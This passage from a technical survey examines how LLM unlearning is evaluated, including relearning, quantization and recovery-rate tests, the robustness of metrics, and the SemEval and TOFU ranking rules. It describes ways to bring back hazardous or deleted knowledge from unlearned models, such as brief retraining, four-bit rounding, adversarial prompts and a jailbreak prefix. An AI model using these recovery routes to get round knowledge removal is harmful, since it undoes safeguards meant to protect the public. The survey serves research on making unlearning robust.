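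Pan and Wang also ran TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% splits as a sequence. Each larger split contains the smaller ones, so each request repeats the earlier ones. This makes the sequence a weak test of whether forgotten authors return. The overlap also distorts the retained scores, because the retain set for the 1% split still contains 18 authors whom the 10% request removes. A perfect filter would therefore refuse 18/198, or 9%, of that set's questions after the last request.

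Their longer experiment avoids this problem. They split 100 TOFU authors into 20 requests of five each and kept the other 100 as the retain set. After each request, they measured the refusal rate separately for every earlier request. None of these rates changed by more than two percentage points as the collection grew to 400 rules, while refusals on the retain set rose from 2% to 5%.

This is good evidence that the rules don't interfere with one another, but not that any knowledge is gone. Pan and Wang acknowledge that all the knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get it.

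## Testing whether the forgetting lasts

Most unlearning methods, unlike ICCU, change the model's weights, but the knowledge may remain in them, suppressed by a small adjustment that later changes can undo. To check for this, a tester alters the unlearned model and asks the forget questions again. The standard scores of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP don't include this step.

### What each test changes

| Test | Change to the unlearned model | What it suggests if the answers return | What a good result leaves open |
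|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Brief training on part of the forget set | The forgetting was shallow, unless the training itself taught the answers | Other or longer training might still work |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Training on a different task, such as arithmetic | Ordinary customization can undo the forgetting | Deliberate relearning might still work |
| Quantization | Lower precision for the stored weights | The forgetting depended on small changes to the weights | Larger changes might still hide the knowledge |

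Which test matters most depends on what will happen to the model. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so its developer needs all three tests. A company that adapts a model for customer service needs to know whether unrelated fine-tuning restores the forgotten knowledge. The quantization test matters even to a developer who never trains the model again, because many products run quantized models to save memory.

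The tests also differ in how much the model can learn from them. Quantization adds no new facts, so answers that return after it were probably still in the weights. Training on arithmetic problems doesn't teach the model virology, though it may restore a damaged model's general ability to answer. Relearning is the hardest to interpret because its training data come from the subject the model is supposed to have forgotten.

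### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to test their 12 unlearning methods against both kinds of further training. The unrelated tasks were solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Both kinds of training brought back some of the forgotten answers, and relearning brought back more.

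NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference generally resisted relearning better than RMU, its variant RR and methods that train a model to refuse. The order could reverse after unrelated fine-tuning, which RMU resisted better than NPO on multiple-choice accuracy. Among the refusal methods, DPO was the most resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, but it wasn't the most resistant to relearning.

A single robustness score would hide this. Suppose a model unlearned with one method scores 30% on the forget questions after relearning and 50% after unrelated fine-tuning, while a model unlearned with another scores 50% and 30%. Both average 40%, but the first is the better choice if the developer fears deliberate relearning, and the second is better if customers will only adapt the model to their own tasks. The reversal is less firmly established than the need for two scores, because Fan and colleagues show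 it for one pair of methods and one type of score, and report the values only as colors in a chart.

Methods designed to make forgetting last mostly did better on both tests. NPO+SAM looks for weights where small changes don't undo the forgetting, and TAR simulates further training during unlearning. RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial training inside the model, didn't consistently improve on RMU. NPO+IRM, which aims to keep the forgetting stable across different training tasks, also did well, but it had an advantage in its developers' setup because the unlearning itself used GSM8K, one of the three tasks in the test.

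Adversarial prompts can also draw hazardous knowledge out of unlearned models. Resistance to these prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that a model could pass MUSE's tests at full precision and recite the forgotten text again after quantization. Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

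Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, quantization rounds weights to multiples of 25 at four bits per weight and of about 1.6 at eight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. Both values round to 25 at four bits, so the change disappears, but they round to 29.7 and 32.8 at eight bits, so it survives.

In this example, even a small change can affect a weight's four-bit value if it crosses a rounding boundary. A weight that moves from 12 to 13 has its four-bit value jump from 0 to 25, so the paper isn't quite right that a change must exceed 12.5. But if the weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 affects only 12% of them at four bits, and all of them at eight. At four bits, most weights therefore have the same value as in a quantized copy of the original model.

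Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model because larger ones damage it. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and MUSE's experiments used a peak rate of 0.00001. Meta trained Llama-3-8B with a rate 30 times as high.

The table gives scores at full precision and then at four bits, on a 100-point scale. "Retained" is again the KnowMem score on the retain set.

| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: retained | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: retained |
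|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 | 0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
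| NPO | 0 → 16.2 | 0 → 25.4 | 0 → 27.9 | 0 → 7.0 | 0 → 5.3 | 0 → 17.8 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

On the news data, quantizing the model unlearned with NPO and retain-set training makes it almost identical to the quantized original on all three scores. Its PrivLeak goes from +107, which indicates severe over-forgetting, to −100, which indicates hardly any forgetting. Its retained knowledge also improves, as expected if quantization reverses the whole edit and not just the forgetting. Quantization also partly repairs the model that plain NPO had badly damaged. The gradient ascent model still scores zero because the damage is too large for rounding to remove.

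Eight-bit quantization barely changed the unlearned models' scores. GPTQ and AWQ are more sophisticated four-bit techniques that use sample texts to limit rounding errors, but on the news data they gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

The paper's main result is that unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits, averaged over the methods that protect the retain set. The 83% seems to be measured against the quantized original model, which had itself lost knowledge. For example, one method's 89% on the books is its VerbMem score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Measured against the original at full precision, the four-bit average is about 62%, still far above 21%.

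The quantized retrained model is a better baseline for judging how much memorization came back. On the books, its VerbMem is 13.6, and the quantized original's is 85.3. NPO with training on the retain set scores 66.0, which is 73% of the way from the retrained model to the original. Gradient ascent with the same training scores 17.9, only 6% of the way, so it still reproduces little more than a model that was never trained on the novels.

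Some of the jumps look smaller in another of the paper's tables, which pairs the same four-bit results for the books with different full-precision scores. For NPO with training on the retain set, that table gives a full-precision KnowMem of 27.4 instead of 13.4, so the rise to 31.9 at four bits would be minor. The rise in VerbMem is large with either set of scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy, SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. When SURE was added to gradient ascent with training on the retain set, VerbMem on the books stayed at zero after quantization, and KnowMem reached only 4.8. But the change that survived quantization was also large enough to do damage that MUSE doesn't measure. Even before quantization, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on general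 factual questions from 6.7 to zero.

### Why WMDP and MUSE gave different results

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on MUSE's books and WMDP's biology questions. The table gives KnowMem for the books and percent accuracy for WMDP and MMLU.

| Benchmark and method | Score | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, NPO | Forgotten books | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 |
| MUSE, NPO | Retained | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
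| MUSE, RMU | Forgotten books | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| MUSE, RMU | Retained | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| WMDP, NPO | Hazardous biology | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| WMDP, NPO | MMLU | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| WMDP, RMU | Hazardous biology | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| WMDP, RMU | MMLU | 60 | 59 | 56 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that removal of hazardous knowledge generally survives quantization better than removal of particular content. The WMDP scores did hold up better, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. On MUSE, quantization brought forgotten content back for only one of the two methods. For the other, RMU, four-bit quantization lowered the score on the forgotten books, but it also cut the score on retained questions by more than half. Fan and colleagues warn that a low forget score after quantization may only mean that the model can no longer answer.

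The contrast may also come from differences in how much unlearning changed the models. NPO's WMDP model scored low on MMLU, which suggests that unlearning had changed it a great deal, and large changes survive rounding. The answer format may matter as well, since KnowMem uses written answers and WMDP uses multiple choice. To isolate the effect of the content, a tester would have to remove both kinds of content from the same model, with edits of similar size, and test both in the same format.

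### Separating recovery from fresh learning

If a model answers a question about a forgotten fact after relearning, it may have recovered the answer or just learned it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish these cases by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

They begin with an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should show no trace of whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The condition is

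I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it as follows:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, and divide them at random into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the groups.
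4. Ask about the fifth.

The four groups contain no answers to the questions in the fifth. If those answers return anyway, the training has probably removed a general tendency to withhold them. Deeb and Roger call the result the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group / accuracy of the original model on the fifth group

Both models get the same further training first, so a benefit that helps them equally, such as practice with the format, largely cancels out.

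The main experiments used Llama-3-8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The test of knowledge from pretraining used dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Recovery rates were at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had reduced retained accuracy by no more than 5%. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced retained accuracy to 25%, the model recovered most of the dates.

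The recovery rate looks high partly because the scores include correct guesses. Suppose that after further training the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 57%, for a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the rate to (57 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 80%, which is still poor evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Results differed for the birthdays of invented people, which the model first learned through fine-tuning, as in TOFU. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. That is about the rate for a model that never knew any of the birthdays, if the original model knew nearly all of them. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that hadn't learned the birthdays, and its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%. This is a little above guessing, but it was the best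 result from many training settings.

They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove, and they warn that tests on injected knowledge may overstate how well unlearning works. The warning applies to TOFU and MUSE, although it rests on one dataset and two of three methods. The quantization results, in which forgetting on MUSE was less durable than on WMDP, need not contradict this warning, because the tests detect different weaknesses. Rounding can undo a small edit even if it removed the injected facts thoroughly. A larger edit can survive rounding even if it only hides what the model knows.

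Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge even when each fact is hidden separately. They stored birthdays in the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays, against 82% on the retained ones. Training the model on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The facts were certainly still in the frozen layers, so the training recovered knowledge the model already had.

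A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because a method might hide each one in a different place. The test also can't assess the removal of a skill such as coding, which doesn't break down into independent facts. The full WMDP was unsuitable for the test because some of its questions measure skills and others rely on the same information.

### When the test supplies the answers

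Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that relearning tests can put information into a model and then count that information as a failure to forget. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and used them to train Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so had never seen those authors. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the remaining questions. An unlearned model that improved in the same way might seem to have remembered something.

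It is less clear what Phi-1.5 learned. It may have become better at the format, or picked up clues in the wording of the options like those Easley and Farquhar found in another multiple-choice version of TOFU. According to the paper, each item also concerns a different person, which conflicts with there being ten questions per author. If questions about one author appeared in both training and testing, some real information may have carried over. Any of these would distort a relearning test.

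Their other findings show that a test can also miss knowledge. On WMDP, relearning needed fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a model may look robust because the tester chose the wrong format. Scoring also affected the result, since relearned models returned to about their original accuracy when the tester compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when the tester compared those of the full answers, particularly after NPO.

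Deeb and Roger's design answers the first objection well for the birthdays. Random dates contain no pattern to learn, and the control shows that training on some of them teaches almost nothing about the rest. The same training on the same birthdays also gave a high recovery rate for RMU and a low one for gradient difference, so the training alone can't have supplied the answers.

For knowledge from pretraining, the answer is only partial. No version of Llama was trained without text about the 20th century, so we have to rely on judgment to say that the dates are independent. Learning the year of one battle might help a model date another in the same war. Such clues could raise the recovery rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 88% across three different datasets. The format problem affects the low rates more than the high ones, since Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain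 text and retrained with multiple-choice questions, and pretraining knowledge came back despite the mismatch.

TOFU allows a direct control, because a tester can give the retrained model the same further training as the others. If O, U and C are the resulting accuracies of the original, unlearned and retrained models on the test facts, then

share recovered = (U − C) / (O − C)

With scores of 80%, 50% and 45%, the share is 5/35, or 14%. Deeb and Roger's formula would give 50/80, or 63%, but the retrained model could reach most of that without ever having known the facts. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers also report how much information a test may have added and how much the model reveals in each question format.

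### Asking indirectly

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery tests with questions that need more than one fact or step. For example, a model may no longer give France as Louis Joseph's country of citizenship but still answer "Europe" when asked on which continent he held citizenship. The benchmark has six types of these questions, built from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books.

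Its "forget quality" is 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before), which is unrelated to TOFU's metric of the same name. A score of 100% means that the model answers no questions correctly after unlearning, and a negative score means that accuracy rose. The table shows this score for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning with task vectors and with AS, which shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set.

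| Question | What it requires | Task vectors | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One fact | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | Following one fact to another | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule | Applying a general rule to a case | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Alias | Recognizing someone under another name | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Shared property | Finding what two things have in common | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | Ruling out the alternatives | 34.9 | 71.0 |
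| Backward | Reasoning from a failed consequence | 27.6 | −43.9 |

Across six methods and three models, the indirect chain questions showed weaker forgetting than the direct ones in 10 of 18 cases and stronger forgetting in the other 8. Some low forgetting scores may come from questions that a model can answer without the forgotten facts. For example, one backward question says that Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and that a certain person doesn't, then asks what follows. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore could answer that the person isn't his student. Testing a control model that lacks the facts would identify such questions, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

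Qian and colleagues try to recover forgotten knowledge by sampling several answers, repeating key words from the question or quantizing the model to four bits. They don't test relearning. Their recovery rate, unlike Deeb and Roger's, is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model then answers correctly. It was higher for indirect than for direct questions in 40 of 54 comparisons. Guessing could explain part of this when the model has several attempts, as with leak@k.

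After quantization, the recovery rate for direct questions was 82–87% with NPO, 78–86% with gradient ascent, and 18–59% with RMU, depending on the model. The models appear to have learned these facts in pretraining, so quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge from pretraining, even though it barely changed the WMDP scores.

No method combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and good reasoning. However, the paper's example of strong forgetting is doubtful, because the text reports a score of 93.0% on Llama for a method called PALU, while the paper's table lists 21.0% for direct questions and at most 80.6% for any type of indirect question.

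The recovery tests can also give very different results. With AS on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, sampling recovered 90.8% of the forgotten direct answers and quantization recovered none. A tester who ran only the quantization test would have concluded that the forgetting was permanent.

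## Checking and combining the metrics

When quantization or further training brings back knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten, the metric may be at fault as well as the unlearning method. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 metrics on models whose training history they knew. They checked whether each metric detects facts that a model knows, and whether its result still holds after changes to the model.

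### Detecting facts that are there

The test uses TOFU's 10% split and one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 copies of the model, 30 with the facts about the 20 authors to be forgotten and 30 without.

The training data varied so that a metric couldn't succeed just by recognizing a style of text. Of the 30 models trained on the facts, some used the original question-answer pairs, some used reworded answers and some used biographies. Of the 30 models without the facts, some trained only on the retained authors, and the rest also trained on either the same questions with wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. Three versions of the data, five learning rates and two lengths of training make 3 · 5 · 2 = 30 models in each group.

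Faithfulness is how well a metric separates the two groups:

faithfulness = AUC(scores of models with the facts, scores of models without them)

As in membership inference, the AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, meaning that the metric ranks the model with the facts above the one without them. Of the 30 · 30 = 900 pairs, extraction strength, with an AUC of 0.92, orders about 828 correctly, and ROUGE, with 0.79, about 711.

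For this test, Dorna and colleagues changed the truth ratio to right / (right + wrong), so that a higher value means more knowledge. The truth ratio of 0.4 in the earlier example becomes 0.71.

None of the 60 models has been through unlearning. A high AUC therefore shows that a metric can distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that never saw them, but not that it can detect whether unlearning has removed facts or only hidden them.

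### Holding up under changes to the model

To test the metrics' robustness, Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. They removed models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, since nobody would use them. For each metric, they also removed models that it still classified as retaining the facts, using the cutoff that had best separated the 60 models. Developers most need to trust a metric's score for the models that remain, which are useful and appear unlearned. Because the second filter depends on the metric, the 12 metrics were not all tested on the same models.

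In the relearning test, both the unlearned models and retrained ones get one pass of training on the forget set. The score compares how much the metric rises for each:

R = min(1, rise for the retrained model / rise for the unlearned model)

Suppose both models score 0.10 on a metric at first. After the training, the retrained model scores 0.40 and the unlearned model scores 0.60. The scores rose by 0.30 and 0.50, so R = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The unlearned model learned faster than the retrained model, which was new to the facts, so it probably still held some of them when it scored 0.10.

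Four-bit quantization adds no facts, so the metric shouldn't rise at all:

Q = min(1, score before quantization / score after quantization)

A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 gives Q = 0.25. The fraction is inverted in the paper, which would give the same metric a perfect 1. This must be a labeling mistake, since a rise counts as a failure in the text. For this test, Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned with a low learning rate, because these are the most vulnerable to rounding.

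They combine the results with two harmonic means:

robustness = 2RQ / (R + Q)

overall = 2 · faithfulness · robustness / (faithfulness + robustness)

For extraction strength, R = 0.68 and Q = 0.95, so robustness is 2 · 0.68 · 0.95 / 1.63 = 0.79. With a faithfulness of 0.92, the overall score is 2 · 0.92 · 0.79 / 1.71 = 0.85, as the paper reports.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) |
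|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE with a paraphrased answer | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
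| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The jailbreak prompt is "Sure, here is the answer:". Dorna and colleagues also tried to read answers from the model's 11th layer, but almost every metric scored 0.99 or 1 on that test, so they left it out of the totals.

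### How far to trust the ratings

Extraction strength comes first however the three results are combined, including with ordinary averages. Its worst result, 0.68, is better than the worst result of any other metric. It also came first in an earlier comparison of four metrics by Wang and colleagues (2025), which used a different definition of robustness.

The truth ratio has the highest faithfulness, but the difference from extraction strength is small. With 30 models on each side, an AUC of 0.92 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07. The truth ratio's weakness under relearning is much clearer. Its R of 0.43 means that models that passed on this metric typically regained the facts more than twice as fast as a retrained model learned them.

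A metric needs to be faithful as well as robust. The probability of a paraphrased answer has the best relearning score, 0.98, but the worst faithfulness, 0.71. A metric that gave every model the same score would never rise after quantization, but it would be useless because it couldn't tell models apart.

Three of the four membership-inference scores are highly faithful, but all four do badly under quantization. A Q of 0.48 means the score roughly doubles after quantization. The formula may account for part of the poor results, because it counts a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. This puts metrics that start near zero, such as the probability of an answer after strong unlearning, at a disadvantage.

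Whether a rise in a metric's score after quantization is a defect of the metric depends on the claim being tested. If quantization restores the forgotten text, a low score before and a high score after both describe the model's behavior correctly, which is what a publisher testing a finished product would want. But if the claim is that the knowledge is gone from the weights, as Dorna and colleagues have in mind, the low first score was misleading.

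The ratings may not carry over even to MUSE. On TOFU, ROUGE has a Q of 0.93 under quantization. But in Zhang and colleagues' results for the MUSE books, quantization raised VerbMem, which is also a ROUGE score, from 0.4 to 66.0 for the model unlearned with NPO and retain-set training. That gives a Q of 0.006. The model had lost only 12% of its score on retained questions, so it would probably have passed a similar utility filter.

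The evidence for hazardous knowledge is even weaker. The test used only facts that a 1B model had learned through fine-tuning on one dataset. Its 12 metrics don't include WMDP accuracy, forget quality or PrivLeak, although they do include the truth ratio and Min-K, on which forget quality and PrivLeak are based. Dorna and colleagues say that researchers need to repeat the work in more settings.

The figures above are from the paper's first version, which covers nine unlearning methods. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 covers 13, and the number of evaluations is unchanged. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues still rate extraction strength best overall and the membership-inference scores least robust. They add that no metric is truly faithful or robust, which is more cautious than the first version, where they called extraction strength and exact memorization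 "particularly reliable".

### The SemEval scoring rule

Even with good metrics, ranking methods requires combining scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this for more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. It used data from the LUME benchmark, which consists of invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The teams had to make two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, forget half of the documents.

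For each kind of document, the organizers tested text continuation with ROUGE-L and short answers with exact matching. They did this for both the forget set and the retain set, which gives 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 scores. They subtracted each forget score from 1 so that higher is always better, then took the harmonic mean of all 12. The final score is an ordinary average of three parts:

final score = (harmonic mean of the 12 scores + membership score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

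membership score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

The membership score is 1 for an AUC of 0.5 and 0 for an AUC of 0 or 1.

To qualify for the main ranking, a 7B model also needed an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494. The table shows the top five teams and SHA256, a team that missed that cutoff. The last column shows the scores recalculated with a harmonic mean of the three parts instead of the ordinary average.

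| Team | 12 scores combined | Membership | MMLU | Final score | With a harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |

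Without the cutoff, SHA256 would have won with a model that had lost almost all the knowledge MMLU tests and scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its two other scores were excellent and made up for this in the ordinary average, so the organizers needed a separate rule to exclude such models. With a harmonic mean, SHA256 would have finished behind AILS-NTUA even without the cutoff. The harmonic mean would also have reversed the order of the teams in second, third and fourth place.

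The three parts of the final score have equal weights, but among the top five, the membership score affects the result far more than MMLU accuracy does. MMLU accuracy ranges only from 0.436 to 0.485, which can change the final score by 0.016. The membership score ranges from 0 to 0.847, which can change it by 0.28. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the single attack used to compute the membership score.

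The membership score also does not show the direction of the error. ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 means an AUC of about 0.02 or 0.98, so its model may have forgotten far too little or far too much. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that information remained in the weights, but ZJUKLAB's forget scores were nearly perfect, so over-forgetting seems at least as likely. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership inference and ROUGE are not enough to judge unlearning. The team has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the ambiguity of the score supports it.

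The competition paper seems to have swapped the 12 separate scores for YNU and ZJUKLAB. The scores listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's result, and those listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's.

The winning model also had problems. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, a loss of about a fifth of its lead over random guessing, and it reportedly produced garbage in response to some prompts.

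### How the rule changes the winner

Dorna and colleagues say that they follow the SemEval procedure in ranking eight methods on TOFU, but they combine the three parts with a harmonic mean. Their parts also differ:

- Forgetting is the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of four metrics: extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer.
- Privacy measures how close the model is to a retrained one on four membership-inference attacks.
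- Utility combines TOFU's Model Utility with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, both relative to the original model.

Two of the methods appear here for the first time. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten, and AltPO trains a model to prefer plausible invented answers. The table gives the three parts, followed by three ways to combine them. The first two combined scores are from the paper, except for the retrained model's score without privacy. The third, the ordinary average, is a recalculation.

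| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
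| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Gradient difference forgets the most but ranks last under the paper's main rule. Its privacy score is close to zero because the unlearned model behaves nothing like one that never saw the data. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. Gradient difference ranks second under the ordinary average that SemEval used.

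A good way to check such a rule is to see whether it ranks the retrained model first, since that model is the standard for successful deletion. Both rules that include privacy do. The rule without privacy gives it 0.47, below six of the eight methods, so that rule is a poor test of deletion. (The paper prints 0.58 for this score, apparently carried over from the main ranking, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

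Even the main rule gives the retrained model only 0.31 for forgetting, because this part of the formula again treats lower scores on the forget set as better, however low they get. The privacy score partly corrects for this, but a forgetting score based on distance from the retrained model would avoid the problem. SimNPO, which now gets 0.32 for forgetting, would then have an almost perfect forgetting score.

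SimNPO's lead over RMU, 0.53 to 0.52, is too small to mean much. RMU forgets more than SimNPO but loses 39% of its utility, so a developer choosing between them needs the three separate scores. On WMDP, nobody can compute the privacy score because there is no retrained model.

### Scores for tuning and scores for the final test

A method's place in these rankings also depends on its settings. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes in settings can cause large swings in results, and that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. The training loss is little help in choosing settings. In the paper's experiments on TOFU, the loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention improved and then got worse.

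Dorna and colleagues argue that developers can choose an unlearning method's settings on the test data, which would be cheating in ordinary machine learning because the model has to work on data it hasn't seen. A developer who has to delete particular records knows what they are, and can reasonably keep adjusting the method until the model no longer reproduces them. But Dorna and colleagues advise against tuning with scores that need a retrained model or matching held-out data, since developers rarely have either.

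They therefore chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and used privacy only in the final ranking. This choice has a large effect on the results. The tuning score is the same as the second rule in the table, under which gradient difference wins. Tuning selected a version of gradient difference that forgets as much as possible, which then lowered its score in the final ranking. A version that forgets less might have scored far better.

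SimNPO may have benefited from the same procedure. If any of its settings had produced much more forgetting at the same utility, tuning would have selected it, and SimNPO's privacy score might have fallen sharply too. The methods also had slightly different numbers of trials. The paper reports 27 for each, but the settings it lists make 20 combinations for gradient difference and 24 for SimNPO.

SemEval separated tuning from testing more strictly. Teams developed their methods on public documents, then submitted code, which the organizers ran on private forget and retain sets. The organizers kept these sets private because a team could otherwise have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and scored very well without unlearning anything.

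Tuning a method on the forget set shows how well it can do on one deletion request if the developer works at it, while running fixed code on a new forget set shows whether the method will handle the next request without more tuning. Because settings transfer poorly, a good result on the first test is weak evidence for a good result on the second.

SemEval's separation was incomplete. Each team could submit up to five versions, and only the best one counted, so luck partly influenced the ranking. Teams also had access to MMLU and knew the cutoff. Most 7B submissions scored above it, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before accuracy fell too far.

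For tuning itself, extraction strength is a practical choice because it is fast. For Llama-3.2-1B, Yang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes for one training run with gradient difference, under 3 minutes for a full set of metrics and about 3 seconds for extraction strength alone. They combine its values on the forget and retain sets into a deviation score, where lower is better:

deviation = 100 · √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

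A model with an extraction strength of 0.05 on the forget set and 0.70 on the retain set has a deviation of about 30. Yang and colleagues found a strong correlation between extraction strength and their overall quality score. Some of that correlation arises because the overall score includes extraction strength. Neither score includes a comparison with a retrained model, so both can favor over-forgetting.

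The overall score also combines forgetting and retention using a root mean square, which favors models with uneven scores. A model with 0.9 for forgetting and 0.1 for retention gets 0.64, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.50. A harmonic mean would give them 0.18 and 0.50.

A tester can therefore use extraction strength, retained questions and a gibberish check to choose settings, and keep the following for the final test:

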